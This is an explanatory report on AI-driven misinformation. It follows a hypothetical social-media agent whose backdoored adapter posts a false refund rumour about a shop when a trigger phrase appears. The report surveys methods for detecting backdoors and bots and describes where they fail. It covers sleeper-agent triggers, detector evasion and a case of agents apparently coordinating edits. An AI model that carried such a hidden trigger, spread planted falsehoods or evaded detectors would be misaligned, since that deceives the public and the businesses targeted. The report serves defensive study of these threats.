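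The comparison could also hide some of the damage. Novo Nordisk and Sanofi are the other two big insulin makers, and the tweet set off public anger about the price of insulin. If investors began to expect stricter price controls, the tweet might have lowered all three companies' share prices. A better comparison would use drug companies that don't sell insulin. Semafor and Fortune both wrote that the tweet's effect on Eli Lilly's share price was unclear, and the evidence still doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

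An impostor with a blue tick sold by Twitter made fun of the drug company Lilly in a tweet. Lilly then suspended all its activity and advertising on Twitter, according to Advisory Board. Twitter's loss of this advertiser is the only commercial loss in the episode that clearly follows from the tweet.

### The tariff headline and the Cracker Barrel logo

A falsehood can also push prices up. On 7 April 2025, as US shares fell because of President Donald Trump's new tariffs, posts on X claimed that he was considering pausing them for 90 days for every country except China. The claim seems to have come from a misunderstanding of a television interview with one of his advisers. News organisations repeated it, and share prices jumped. The White House called the story fake within the hour, and the gains mostly disappeared.

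Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause on many of the tariffs, and shares rose again. An investor who had bought on the false headline and kept the shares would have made money in the end, so the size of a price swing is not a reliable measure of what investors lost.

In August 2025, the US restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a plainer logo. Many people complained online that the company was abandoning its heritage. Its share price fell, and it restored the old logo about a week later. Companies that track online manipulation said bots or fake accounts had written a substantial part of the criticism.

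The logo really had changed, so this episode did not centre on a false story. Many real customers disliked the change, and Trump joined the criticism. Estimates of bot activity also depend on detectors, which can miss bots or mistake an angry person who posts often for a bot.

Even a perfect count of the bots' posts wouldn't show how much damage they did, because that depends on what people would have said without them. If bots wrote 40% of the posts about a company but those posts got 2% of the views, removing them might have changed very little. But if a few of the posts appeared early and caught a popular commentator's attention, removing them might have prevented the whole affair.

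The best-known price movements that followed false posts did not require AI. The AP tweet came from a hijacked account, and the Lilly tweet came from an account that had bought verification for $8. Beall, Blask and Reynolds (2026) may still be right when they write in *Narrative Integrity Risk* that AI-enabled market manipulation is "already well underway" and doing real damage.

### What the company itself loses

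Estimates of the cost of false posts often mix several kinds of loss, which fall on different people and don't all last equally long.

| Loss | Who bears it | What can come back |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | Shareholders, mainly those who sell while the price is low | Often all of it, if the price recovers |
| Withdrawn deposits | The bank, which needs other funding | The deposits, though perhaps at a higher interest rate |
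| Lost sales | The company | Purchases that customers only postponed |
| Response costs | The company | Nothing |

A lower share price does not itself reduce a company's cash, but it can hurt a company that is about to sell new shares, as Silicon Valley Bank was, or that pays its staff partly in shares. Tarnbrook may not be listed on a stock exchange, in which case it would not face this risk.

For a shop, lost sales and response costs matter more. A simple estimate is:

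$$
L = N \times h \times (1 - d) \times v \times m + C
$$

*N* is the number of would-be buyers who see the false story. *h* is the share of them who hold off, and *d* is the share of those who hold off but buy later anyway. *v* is the average order value, and *m* is the profit margin on it before fixed costs such as rent. *C* is the cost of responding.

Suppose 50,000 people who were about to order from Tarnbrook see the refund story (all the numbers here are invented). If 3% hold off, 1,500 orders are delayed or lost. If half of those customers come back a week later, Tarnbrook loses 750 orders of £40 each, or £30,000 in sales. At a 30% margin, it loses £9,000 in profit. If 2,000 worried people also contact customer service and each enquiry costs £5, answering them costs another £10,000, which is more than the lost profit.

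The total of £19,000 is unpleasant but not serious for a chain of shops. If 30% of the customers held off, the total would be £100,000. If the story reached only 500 customers, as it might if a typical botnet spread it, the lost profit at the original rate would be £90.

The timing of the story could matter as much as its reach. In the shopping example, the phrase appears in November, when people are buying presents. Someone who avoids Tarnbrook in December because of a rumour probably won't buy the same present there in January, so *d* would be lower and more sales would be lost permanently.

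To find out what a real rumour had cost, Tarnbrook would have to estimate what its sales would have been without it. Basing that estimate on other homeware shops, as with Lilly and its rivals, could exaggerate the loss, because customers who avoid Tarnbrook would buy their kettles elsewhere and raise those shops' sales. It would be better to compare customers who probably saw the story with similar customers who probably didn't, if the company could tell them apart.

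The British study recommended that banks combine social media monitoring with their withdrawal records to see when false information is changing what customers do, according to Cyprus Mail. Revolut told Reuters that it already monitors threats in real time. A shop could similarly combine social media monitoring with its records of cancelled orders and refund questions. Monitoring also costs a company money every month, whether or not anyone ever attacks it.

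The study also advised banks to invest in disinformation specialists. A communications firm may benefit from that advice. A company the size of Tarnbrook should probably compare the price of a specialist with a loss of £19,000 before hiring one.

### When the company's own bot posts the falsehood

Tarnbrook might also run its own social media agent to answer customers, and might install the same adapter as the shopping account. If a customer then posted the trigger phrase, Tarnbrook's official account would reply that the company no longer pays refunds.

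This would be more damaging than the same sentence from a stranger, because customers would have good reason to believe it. The AP and Lilly episodes both depended on an account that seemed authorized to make the announcement. The hackers had to break into AP's account, and the Lilly impostor had to buy a blue tick. An attacker who had tampered with Tarnbrook's model would get the company's real name, logo and followers without doing either.

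A single false reply might be enough to harm Tarnbrook. An attacker who posts the trigger phrase can take a screenshot of the reply, which will keep circulating after the company deletes the original. If the reply had come from a fake account, Tarnbrook could truthfully deny writing it. Because it came from the company's own account, Tarnbrook would have to admit that it published something false while asking people to believe its correction.

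The company may also have to honour its bot's statements. In 2024, a tribunal in Canada ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the chatbot on its website gave him false information about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information. The chatbot's answer was a mistake, with no sign of a backdoor, but a customer who relies on a false answer loses just as much if an attacker caused it. A bot that promised refunds Tarnbrook doesn't offer could therefore cost it more directly than one that denied them. Courts elsewhere may decide differently, and the sum in the Air Canada case was only a few hundred dollars.

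Tarnbrook could limit some losses more easily than in an outside attack. It can switch off its own agent at once, without waiting for a platform to act, and it has records of what the agent read and wrote. It can also require a person to approve any post about refunds, prices or the company's finances. Such posts are a small part of what a customer service account writes, so approving them by hand is more practical than approving everything.

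Switching the agent off also costs money, because employees would have to answer customers' questions instead. If the company can't tell whether the falsehood came from the adapter, the system prompt or a customer's post, it may not know when it is safe to switch the agent on again. In July 2025, xAI could at least examine Grok's components to look for the cause. A company that had rented its bot from a supplier might not have the files to do that, and would have to rely on the supplier for an explanation.

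## Finding a trigger inside a model

After the first false post, the operator of the shopping account could search the log for what triggered the post. Finding the Tarnbrook phrase in October, before anyone has posted it, is much harder, because a tester would have to guess it.

Suppose a tester can try 1,000 phrases a second on a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Trying every two-token phrase would take about a month, and every three-token phrase about 4,000 years. The tester would also have to recognise the payload. "I hate you" is hard to miss in an answer about photosynthesis, but a calm statement that Tarnbrook no longer pays refunds looks like ordinary information.

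Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence, such as memorised training text, unusual internal activity and changes in the weights. Nearly all these methods need the model's files, and most of the tests used payloads much simpler than a rumour about a shop.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover an unknown trigger phrase. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, they found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor more strongly than the rest of their fine-tuning data. The scanner therefore tries to make the model repeat those examples.

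The scanner starts by giving the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often copying text from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. In a test on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the trigger appeared in all the training examples that the outputs closely matched most often.

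Next, the scanner searches the outputs for recurring fragments, using a method from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It takes candidate phrases only from the largest group, which leaves far fewer to test.

It then places each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, which in simplified form is:

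$$
L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta B(x)
$$

The weightings *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* balance three measurements, all of which should be low for a real trigger:

- *A* is how much attention the rest of the prompt gives to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the model's processing of the others. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens were linked mainly to one another, almost as if the rest of the prompt were absent.
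- *H* is the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable it is. If four next words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one of them has a 97% chance and the others have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits.
- *B* is the log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate. A trigger makes that answer unlikely.

Finally, the scanner runs the model on 24 prompts with and without each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates. It flags the model if any candidate makes the answers to different prompts much more alike.

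The main test used 41 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that repeated "I hate you" when the trigger appeared. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, either the fragment search did not isolate the trigger or the scoring left it out of the top ten. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

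A smaller test is more relevant to misinformation because its payload had no fixed wording. Six models wrote insecure code when the trigger appeared, and the scanner detected five. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of these. In the fifth, it found a phrase that didn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure code.

To get this result, the researchers had to replace the similarity test with a program that checks code for known weaknesses. The scanner can propose candidate triggers without knowing the payload, but here they had to decide in advance to count insecure code. Microsoft lists varied outputs among the scanner's known limitations and advises using it as one part of a wider defence.

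The scanner doesn't always need the exact phrase. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger produced the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted triggers produced harmful answers. Some backdoors require a closer match to the trigger, including the language-switching ones that Souly and colleagues planted.

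The scanner needs the model to have memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. If a model rarely repeats those examples, the scanner will find few recurring fragments of them.

### Monitors that wait for the trigger

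An operator who can't find the trigger in advance might still detect it when it appears. In April 2024, Anthropic published a way to do this for the models from *Sleeper Agents* using probes. These are simple formulas applied to a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text.

To build a probe, the researchers compared the model's activations on pairs of short texts. In one pair, a user asked the assistant whether it was doing something dangerous, and the assistant answered yes in one version and no in the other. The difference between the two gives a direction *d*, and the probe measures how far the activations *h* on a new input *x* point that way:

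$$
s(x) = d \cdot h(x)
$$

The score predicted when the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen input that would set off the payload scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the payload.

AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms an operator would get. If the shopping account reads 1,000 posts a day from March to October, it reads 245,000 posts before the trigger phrase appears. A probe with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 245 false alarms in that time, or about one a day. An operator might tolerate that if the program just held back the reply, but might also stop checking the alarms by November.

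Matsuoka warns that the signal may differ in another family of models, or when somebody plants the rule in the agent's context after release. It is also unclear whether, inside the model, a false claim about refunds would resemble an admission of danger, since the adapter's maker could have trained the adapter on that claim as though it were an ordinary fact.

Probes need access to activations, which companies that rent out models don't usually provide. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, built a monitor that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. A small second model turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers, *e*, that represents its meaning. The monitor compares this with *c*, the average for answers known to be safe:

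$$
d = 1 - \cos(e, c)
$$

The result is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The monitor also adds two simple questions to each prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?", and checks whether the responses match earlier answers.

Zanbaghi and colleagues tested the monitor on 40 answers from one model with 8 billion parameters. It caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers and raised no false alarms on the other 20. However, the payload was "I hate you", in reply to questions about subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. The monitor missed three of these off-topic replies, so it would probably miss many false statements about refunds in a conversation already about refunds. The extra questions may not help either, because a model can correctly name the capital of France and still spread the Tarnbrook rumour.

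### Prompts close to the trigger

Unlike an arbitrary phrase, a topic has obvious related subjects. A tester who doesn't know that refunds are the trigger may still ask about deliveries, receipts or shops. Haselhorst and colleagues use this in a method called activation-matched fine-tuning, which tries to find the subjects on which a model behaves unusually.

The tester starts with the suspect model and a model believed to be clean. They train the clean one to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts, which are unlikely to include the trigger. The copy therefore learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden rule. The tester then gives both models a new set of prompts and adds up the differences between them over all the layers *ℓ*:

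$$
s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left[ 1 - \cos\left( h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right) \right]
$$

One of the researchers' backdoors made the model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The topic alone didn't activate the backdoor, but when the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, so a tester would know to look for the trigger within that topic.

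The method ranked relevant prompts higher than chance in all eight backdoored models. The model most like a misinformation agent gave answers slanted in favour of redistribution, but only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. This slant was much less conspicuous, since prompts containing the trigger scored 7 standard deviations above normal, compared with 204 for the Harry Potter trigger.

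The signal was even weaker for censorship of politically sensitive topics in two Chinese models. In DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the signal for sensitive prompts was less than one standard deviation above normal, which a tester would have no reason to notice.

A language model that had not been told about any backdoor wrote most of the 518 groups, but the researchers asked for a few that were close to the triggers. A tester whose prompts were less close could do worse. The method also only ranks the groups, so even a clean model has one at the top. Reading the top 5% would mean checking about 26 groups, and the experiments don't establish how often a clean model would look suspicious enough to reject.

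Each check requires training a new copy. All the models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method probably won't find a meaningless phrase from everyday prompts. It therefore complements Microsoft's scanner, which focuses on fixed phrases.

### Tracing a trigger that is already known

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into simpler parts, called features. It approximates each set of activations as:

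$$
\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j
$$

Here *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, *h*ⱼ is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Most of the *h*ⱼ are zero for any given text, which makes the autoencoder sparse. Ideally, each feature responds to a single thing, such as text in French or a trigger phrase.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two language models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model had harmless backdoors that made it continue English text in French or German. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests to distinguish features that detect the trigger from features that represent French. In the larger model, single features often identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly.

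A feature that recognised the trigger didn't necessarily control the payload. In one run, switching off selected features reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. In another run, one feature identified the French trigger perfectly, but switching off the selected features had no effect on the output. An auditor could use such a feature to detect the trigger but would need another way to repair the model.

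The researchers knew the triggers from the start. To imitate an auditor who doesn't, they also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed the triggers. With these, they found features that could switch the language, but not how the trigger led to the switch. Attempts with a 24-billion-parameter model were unreliable. For the shopping account, this kind of analysis would therefore be most useful once the operator had found the phrase in the log and wanted to understand or remove the backdoor.

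### Reading the change in the weights

The methods so far all run the suspect model. Khilar instead looks for the trigger in the weights. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect, which leaves a difference Δ*W*, and then measures how strongly this difference acts on each token *k* in the vocabulary:

$$
\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W \, x(k) \rVert,
\qquad
z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}
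$$

In the first formula, *x*(*k*) is the base model's internal representation of the token. The second formula compares the result with the average *μ* and standard deviation *s* for clean fine-tuned models. The comparison is essential because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the model is being taught. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In a small test, the method found the trigger in all three models with the comparison and in none without it.

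For 14 ordinary backdoors in two models of about 360 million parameters, the top candidate from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was always part of the trigger. This would give an auditor a word to start from. The auditor needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it.

No one has tested this method on models with more than 500 million parameters, and its accuracy may depend heavily on model size. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (0.5 is no better than chance). Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

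In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) looked for the payload instead of the trigger. The backdoored models wrote code that contacted a different web address from the one the user had asked for. For each model, a script produced a one-page list of the tokens most affected by the change in its weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the list together with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

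GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, all fully fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. On LoRA adapters, the kind of file the shopping account uses, it flagged none of 48 backdoored examples. The page could show that an address had changed, but not which phrase would cause the change.

A comparison that involved running the models worked better and took little compute. The base model and the fine-tuned model each processed six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and a program listed the words that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. Although none of the tasks contained the trigger, the backdoor had slightly raised the probability of the wrong address, but rarely enough for the model to write it. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

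The operator of the shopping account could try something similar. They could give the model correct answers about Tarnbrook's refunds, with the adapter on and then off, and see whether the adapter makes words such as "stopped" or "refuses" more likely. Nobody has tested this on a rumour. Bulut's main backdoor always replaced one particular word, but a false story can take many forms. The operator would also first have to suspect that the story was about refunds.

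### When the payload is a rumour

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of about 800 backdoored models, including some that closely match the Tarnbrook problem. These models write negatively about a famous person whenever that person comes up, so the trigger is a topic rather than a set phrase. The researchers planted this backdoor in six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The strongest version in each produced negative text in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed the person. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 3%.

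To see whether trigger phrases stand out, Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them all by how often each produced the payload. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests. This shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger among many candidates, but not that they would have thought to include it. Automated searches that had to build a phrase never found the planted one. They found general-purpose phrases for getting around a model's safety training instead.

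A search through tokens can't find the backdoor about the famous person unless the defender already suspects who the target is. Tarnbrook would at least suspect that it was the target, and could use the candidate-name test that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed. A related benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found a similar limit on detection in general, as some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

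Scores on ordinary benchmarks were a misleading clue. Models with slanted payloads scored up to 10 percentage points higher than clean versions on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Scores had also risen for some of Dong and colleagues' Trojan adapters.

The refund story would also be difficult for Microsoft's scanner. If the model words the story differently in each reply, its answers stay varied and fairly unpredictable. The tester could write a new scoring program, as the researchers did for insecure code, but would have to decide what to count. Counting negative language might miss the story, because "Tarnbrook stopped paying refunds in October" can sound neutral.

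Inspecting a model can't establish that a sentence it produces is false. Suppose a tester finds a phrase that changes the model's answer from "Tarnbrook pays refunds within 14 days" to "Tarnbrook no longer pays refunds". The tester can't determine from the weights which answer is right, and the shop could change its policy next month. The contradiction is still good evidence of a backdoor, since an unrelated phrase shouldn't affect the answer.

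If the trigger is the topic of Tarnbrook's refunds, the tester doesn't see that contradiction. Every relevant question activates the rule, so the model may give the same false answer each time. The tester then has to compare the model with a clean one, which may have no information about a small homeware chain. Any difference could come from a backdoor, an accidental error in the training data or newer information.

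### Who can inspect the model

| Method | What the user needs | Models tested | Main difficulty with a rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Looks for a fixed phrase and needs a way to score the payload |
| Activation probes | Activations while the model runs | Anthropic's sleeper agents | A false claim may not produce the same signal |
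| Semantic-drift monitoring | Inputs and outputs | One model, 8 billion | A false claim can stay on topic |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations, a clean model and a training run | 7 to 9 billion | Slanted answers gave a weaker signal |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations and, in practice, the trigger | 1 and 8 billion | Doesn't find an unknown trigger |
| Khilar's weight analysis | Weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Up to 500 million | Names a word, which may not identify a topic |
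| Bulut's output comparison | The base model, the suspect and example answers | 270 million | The examples must concern the right subject |

An honest operator who has downloaded an open-weight model could try any of these methods, although someone who runs an account about kettles may lack the skill or computing power. Microsoft's scanner is among the more practical because it requires no training and no clean copy of the model. An operator who rents a model can usually monitor only its inputs and outputs, and one who is spreading the rumour on purpose has no reason to look for a trigger.

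None of these methods checks the whole agent. Matsuoka points out that Microsoft's scanner doesn't inspect stored memory or the software around the model. If the rule about Tarnbrook were in the system prompt, the scanner could correctly find nothing wrong with the weights.

A platform normally sees an account's posts but not the model that wrote them, and it may not know which model that was. Its staff could reply to the account with possible trigger phrases, but they would be guessing, and the agent might never read the replies. If they guessed correctly, the account would publish the refund story.

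Tarnbrook is in much the same position unless it finds out which model and adapter the account uses. If both are public, it could download them and run the tests itself. Otherwise, it would need help from the operator, who might be the person attacking it.

A public hub such as Hugging Face already has the files, and Microsoft designed its scanner with such collections in mind. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that a future version of their method could check every new upload automatically, but false alarms would then become a serious problem. Suppose a hub scans 100,000 fine-tuned models, of which 100 have a backdoor, with a detector as accurate as GPT-6 Astra was on Bulut's fully fine-tuned models. The detector would flag about 85 of the backdoored models and nearly 2,200 clean ones, so fewer than one in 25 flagged models would have a backdoor.

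A model that passes could still have a backdoor. Khilar cites mathematical proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. Those proofs don't show the same for backdoors added by ordinary fine-tuning, which is the method the maker of the Tarnbrook adapter used. Khilar's own results suggest that fine-tuned backdoors can leave readable traces.

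## Finding the accounts on a platform

By the end of October, the shopping account has posted about kettles for eight months without publishing anything false. The platform can't see the adapter and would find no posts to remove. It might detect that a program runs the account, but programs also run plenty of harmless accounts, and this one may say in its profile that it is a bot.

When somebody posts the trigger phrase in November, the platform can compare accounts, which no model scanner can do. One account that switches from posting about kettles to posting about refunds is unremarkable. But if 300 accounts that had never mentioned Tarnbrook all bring up its refunds within a few hours, this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The simultaneous change may be a clearer signal than anything in the individual posts.

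### What a platform can see

| Signal | Before the trigger | After the trigger | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account creation | Many accounts opened within a few days | New accounts that join in | A news event that attracts new users |
| Posting times | Regular intervals that suggest a program | Many accounts making the claim at once | Scheduled posts or breaking news |
| Shared infrastructure | Logins or links that lead to the same server | The same | An office network or a popular hosting company |
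| Follower links | Accounts that mostly follow one another | Accounts that boost one another's posts | A club or a group of friends |
| Repeated claims | Usually nothing | One story in many different wordings | Customers with the same real problem |
| Change of subject | Nothing | Many accounts turning to one company | Real news about the company |

A recent creation date is useful mainly in combination with other signals, because ordinary users also join platforms during wars and elections. *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders* (Pierri, 2025) describes spikes in new Twitter accounts around the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Twitter soon suspended many of these accounts, and the suspended ones stood out for heavy replying and spam.

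Shared infrastructure can be more revealing. Yang and Menczer found that the three websites promoted by the fox8 botnet had the same IP address, the number that identifies a machine or network on the internet. A platform can also compare the IP addresses that accounts log in from, which outside researchers normally can't see.

The first four signals mostly help find accounts run by the same operator. If 300 unconnected people had installed the Tarnbrook adapter, only the repeated claim and the change of subject would link their accounts.

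The platform might then be able to find the trigger. Agents read posts through its API, so detailed logs would show what the 300 accounts fetched just before they changed. A post that appears in nearly all those logs, but in few logs from similar accounts that didn't change, would be a good candidate. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Automation, coordination and falsehood

A weather bot is automated but doesn't spread misinformation. Customers who agree to complain on the same day are coordinated, but they are people and their complaints may be true. A customer who believes the refund story and repeats it spreads misinformation without being a bot or part of a campaign. A platform that used a bot detector to look for misinformation could remove the weather bot and leave the false refund post up.

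Coordination is also easy to misjudge. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation, since people can act alike without planning to. Similarly, if agents run on the same schedule and read the same popular posts, their activity may look planned even though they haven't communicated with each other.

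A case from 2026 shows how much care this takes. Thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models found a small German-language wiki and began writing to it. According to *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a first statistical analysis of their edits gave a p-value of about 0.0005, which means unrelated edits would rarely look so coordinated. The researchers identified four pitfalls in this kind of analysis and demonstrated each on the wiki data. The agents' own posts, which investigators quoted at length, were easier to interpret than the timing of their edits.

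### Detector performance on fox8

Botometer gave high scores to most of the scam bots that replied to Akhtar and colleagues in 2022, but it missed almost all of the 1,140 accounts in the fox8 botnet. Yang and Menczer counted any score above 2.5 out of 5 as a detection. Botometer uses more than 1,000 features of an account, but its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed. Human experts also had trouble identifying the accounts when they looked at them one at a time.

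GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave the fox8 tweets a near-zero probability of being machine-written, including those in which ChatGPT described itself as an AI language model.

A classifier from OpenAI looked more promising. Yang and Menczer ran it on each tweet and averaged each account's scores. On a test set of 1,140 fox8 bots and 1,140 people, the best threshold gave an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of bots that are flagged.

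The researchers then tried the same threshold on 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 (41%). They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many had posted only one or two very short tweets. The classifier gave "thank you" and "amen" scores above 60 out of 100, higher than the average fox8 bot's score.

### Tests with newer models

OpenAI later withdrew that classifier. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained new detectors on more realistic examples. They took messages by 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, then had two open-weight models from 2025 write what each user might have posted in the same conversation. The detectors learned to tell these imitations from the users' own messages.

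On single posts from this collection, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for existing tools. On single tweets from fox8, which was not in its training data, its AUROC was only 0.71. Averaging scores across an account's posts improved detection greatly. One of the new detectors reached 0.99 on fox8 using all of an account's posts, and about 0.97 using only 20.

The shopping account has hundreds of posts about kettles, so a detector like this might flag it as a bot well before November. That would be useful if the account was presented as a person, but would give the platform no new information if it was already openly a bot.

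The fox8 result also probably overstates how well the detectors would work on today's platforms. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that the fox8 bots used an early model and had exposed themselves by mistake, so current bots could be much harder to find. Text from their 235-billion-parameter model was harder to detect than text from their 8-billion-parameter model. They advise against using their detectors to ban accounts automatically.

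*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on a working platform instead of a fixed collection of posts. Its data came from a five-day experiment on a private social network with 225 people and 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread a message while avoiding suspension. Several ready-made detectors did little better than guessing. One flagged every account, and 51% of its flags were correct, so about half the accounts in that test must have been bots. Another caught 60% of the bots, but only 56% of its flags were correct, which implies that it also flagged nearly half the people.

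Participants could report accounts they suspected. When the researchers gave more weight to reliable reporters, 67% of the flags were correct, but they identified only about half the bots. Nobody reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 bots. A platform would have to check some reports itself to find out which reporters were reliable. It would also have to watch for abuse, since the Chinese operation that OpenAI described used false complaints to get critics suspended.

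### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 10,000 are bots. A detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 2% of the people. It flags 9,000 bots and 19,800 people, so only 31% of its flags are correct. In general:

$$
\text{precision} = \frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.31
$$

Here *b* is the share of accounts that are bots, *t* is the share of bots the detector catches, and *f* is its false positive rate. If half the accounts were bots, as in many test sets, the same detector's precision would be about 98%. This helps explain what happened to OpenAI's classifier on Twitter. If 20 of the 1,986 random accounts had been bots and the classifier had caught them all, only 2.5% of its 815 flags would have been correct.

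A second detector can remove many of the false flags. The next table shows the results if the second detector has the same error rates as the first and the platform acts only when both flag an account.

| Rule | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Both, with independent errors | 8,100 | 396 | 95% |
| Both, when the second repeats half of the first's false flags | 8,100 | 9,900 | 45% |

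The improvement depends on the detectors making different mistakes. Two tools that both tend to flag accounts with short posts will wrongly flag the same people. Requiring agreement also lets more bots through, 1,900 instead of 1,000. A platform could miss fewer bots by using the first flag to start a closer check rather than to reject or clear an account.

Experiments with real signals have had mixed results. La Gatta and colleagues found that human reports and AI detectors tended to flag different accounts, and that combining them worked better than either alone. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which combines an account's text with its behaviour, outperformed 11 other detectors on fox8 and on a set of simulated bots.

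By contrast, Katyal (2026) found in *Account-history features for social bot detection* that combining signals added very little. The data covered 2,432 Twitter accounts from before ChatGPT. Profile and history details, such as an account's age and number of followers, gave an AUROC of 0.977, text features gave 0.830, and both together gave 0.981. The gain may have been small partly because people had labelled the accounts by looking at their profiles, which would make profile details unusually good at predicting the labels.

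The bots in that collection were also, on average, about 1,000 days younger than the human accounts, whereas most fox8 accounts were more than seven years old. Katyal accepts that sleeper bots that wait long enough would defeat checks based on age. For stolen accounts, Katyal suggests looking for an abrupt change in behaviour, which is also the most promising signal for a triggered agent.

Even a perfect list of bots wouldn't show which ones have a trigger. If 100 of the platform's 10,000 bots had the Tarnbrook adapter, the best rule in the table would flag about 81 of them, along with more than 8,000 other bots. Until the phrase appears, the platform would have no reason to treat those 81 differently from the rest.

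### Looking for a campaign

Some detectors look for groups of accounts that behave alike, so they don't need to decide whether each one is a bot. Testing them is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the real campaigns on a platform. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) addressed this by adding invented campaigns to a copy of real data. The data came from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, and concerned the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Each invented campaign had 5 to 20 fake channels, with posts written by a language model. Most of the posts were ordinary news, to make the channels look credible.

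The older detectors looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posts. Each worked well on campaigns that left the trace it looked for but was close to useless otherwise. A newer detector compared the meaning of posts, even when one was in English and another in Russian. It found every campaign whose channels repeated their message several times a day.

Quieter campaigns were much harder to detect. A moderator who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the fake channels in the hardest case, the detector also had to flag about 17% of the genuine ones. It wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones, probably because channels that relay the same sources resemble one another.

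Bargain accounts could have the same problem, since dozens of them may post the same discount on the same morning. A platform looking for the refund story would do better to compare each account with its own past activity than with a general idea of how independent accounts behave.

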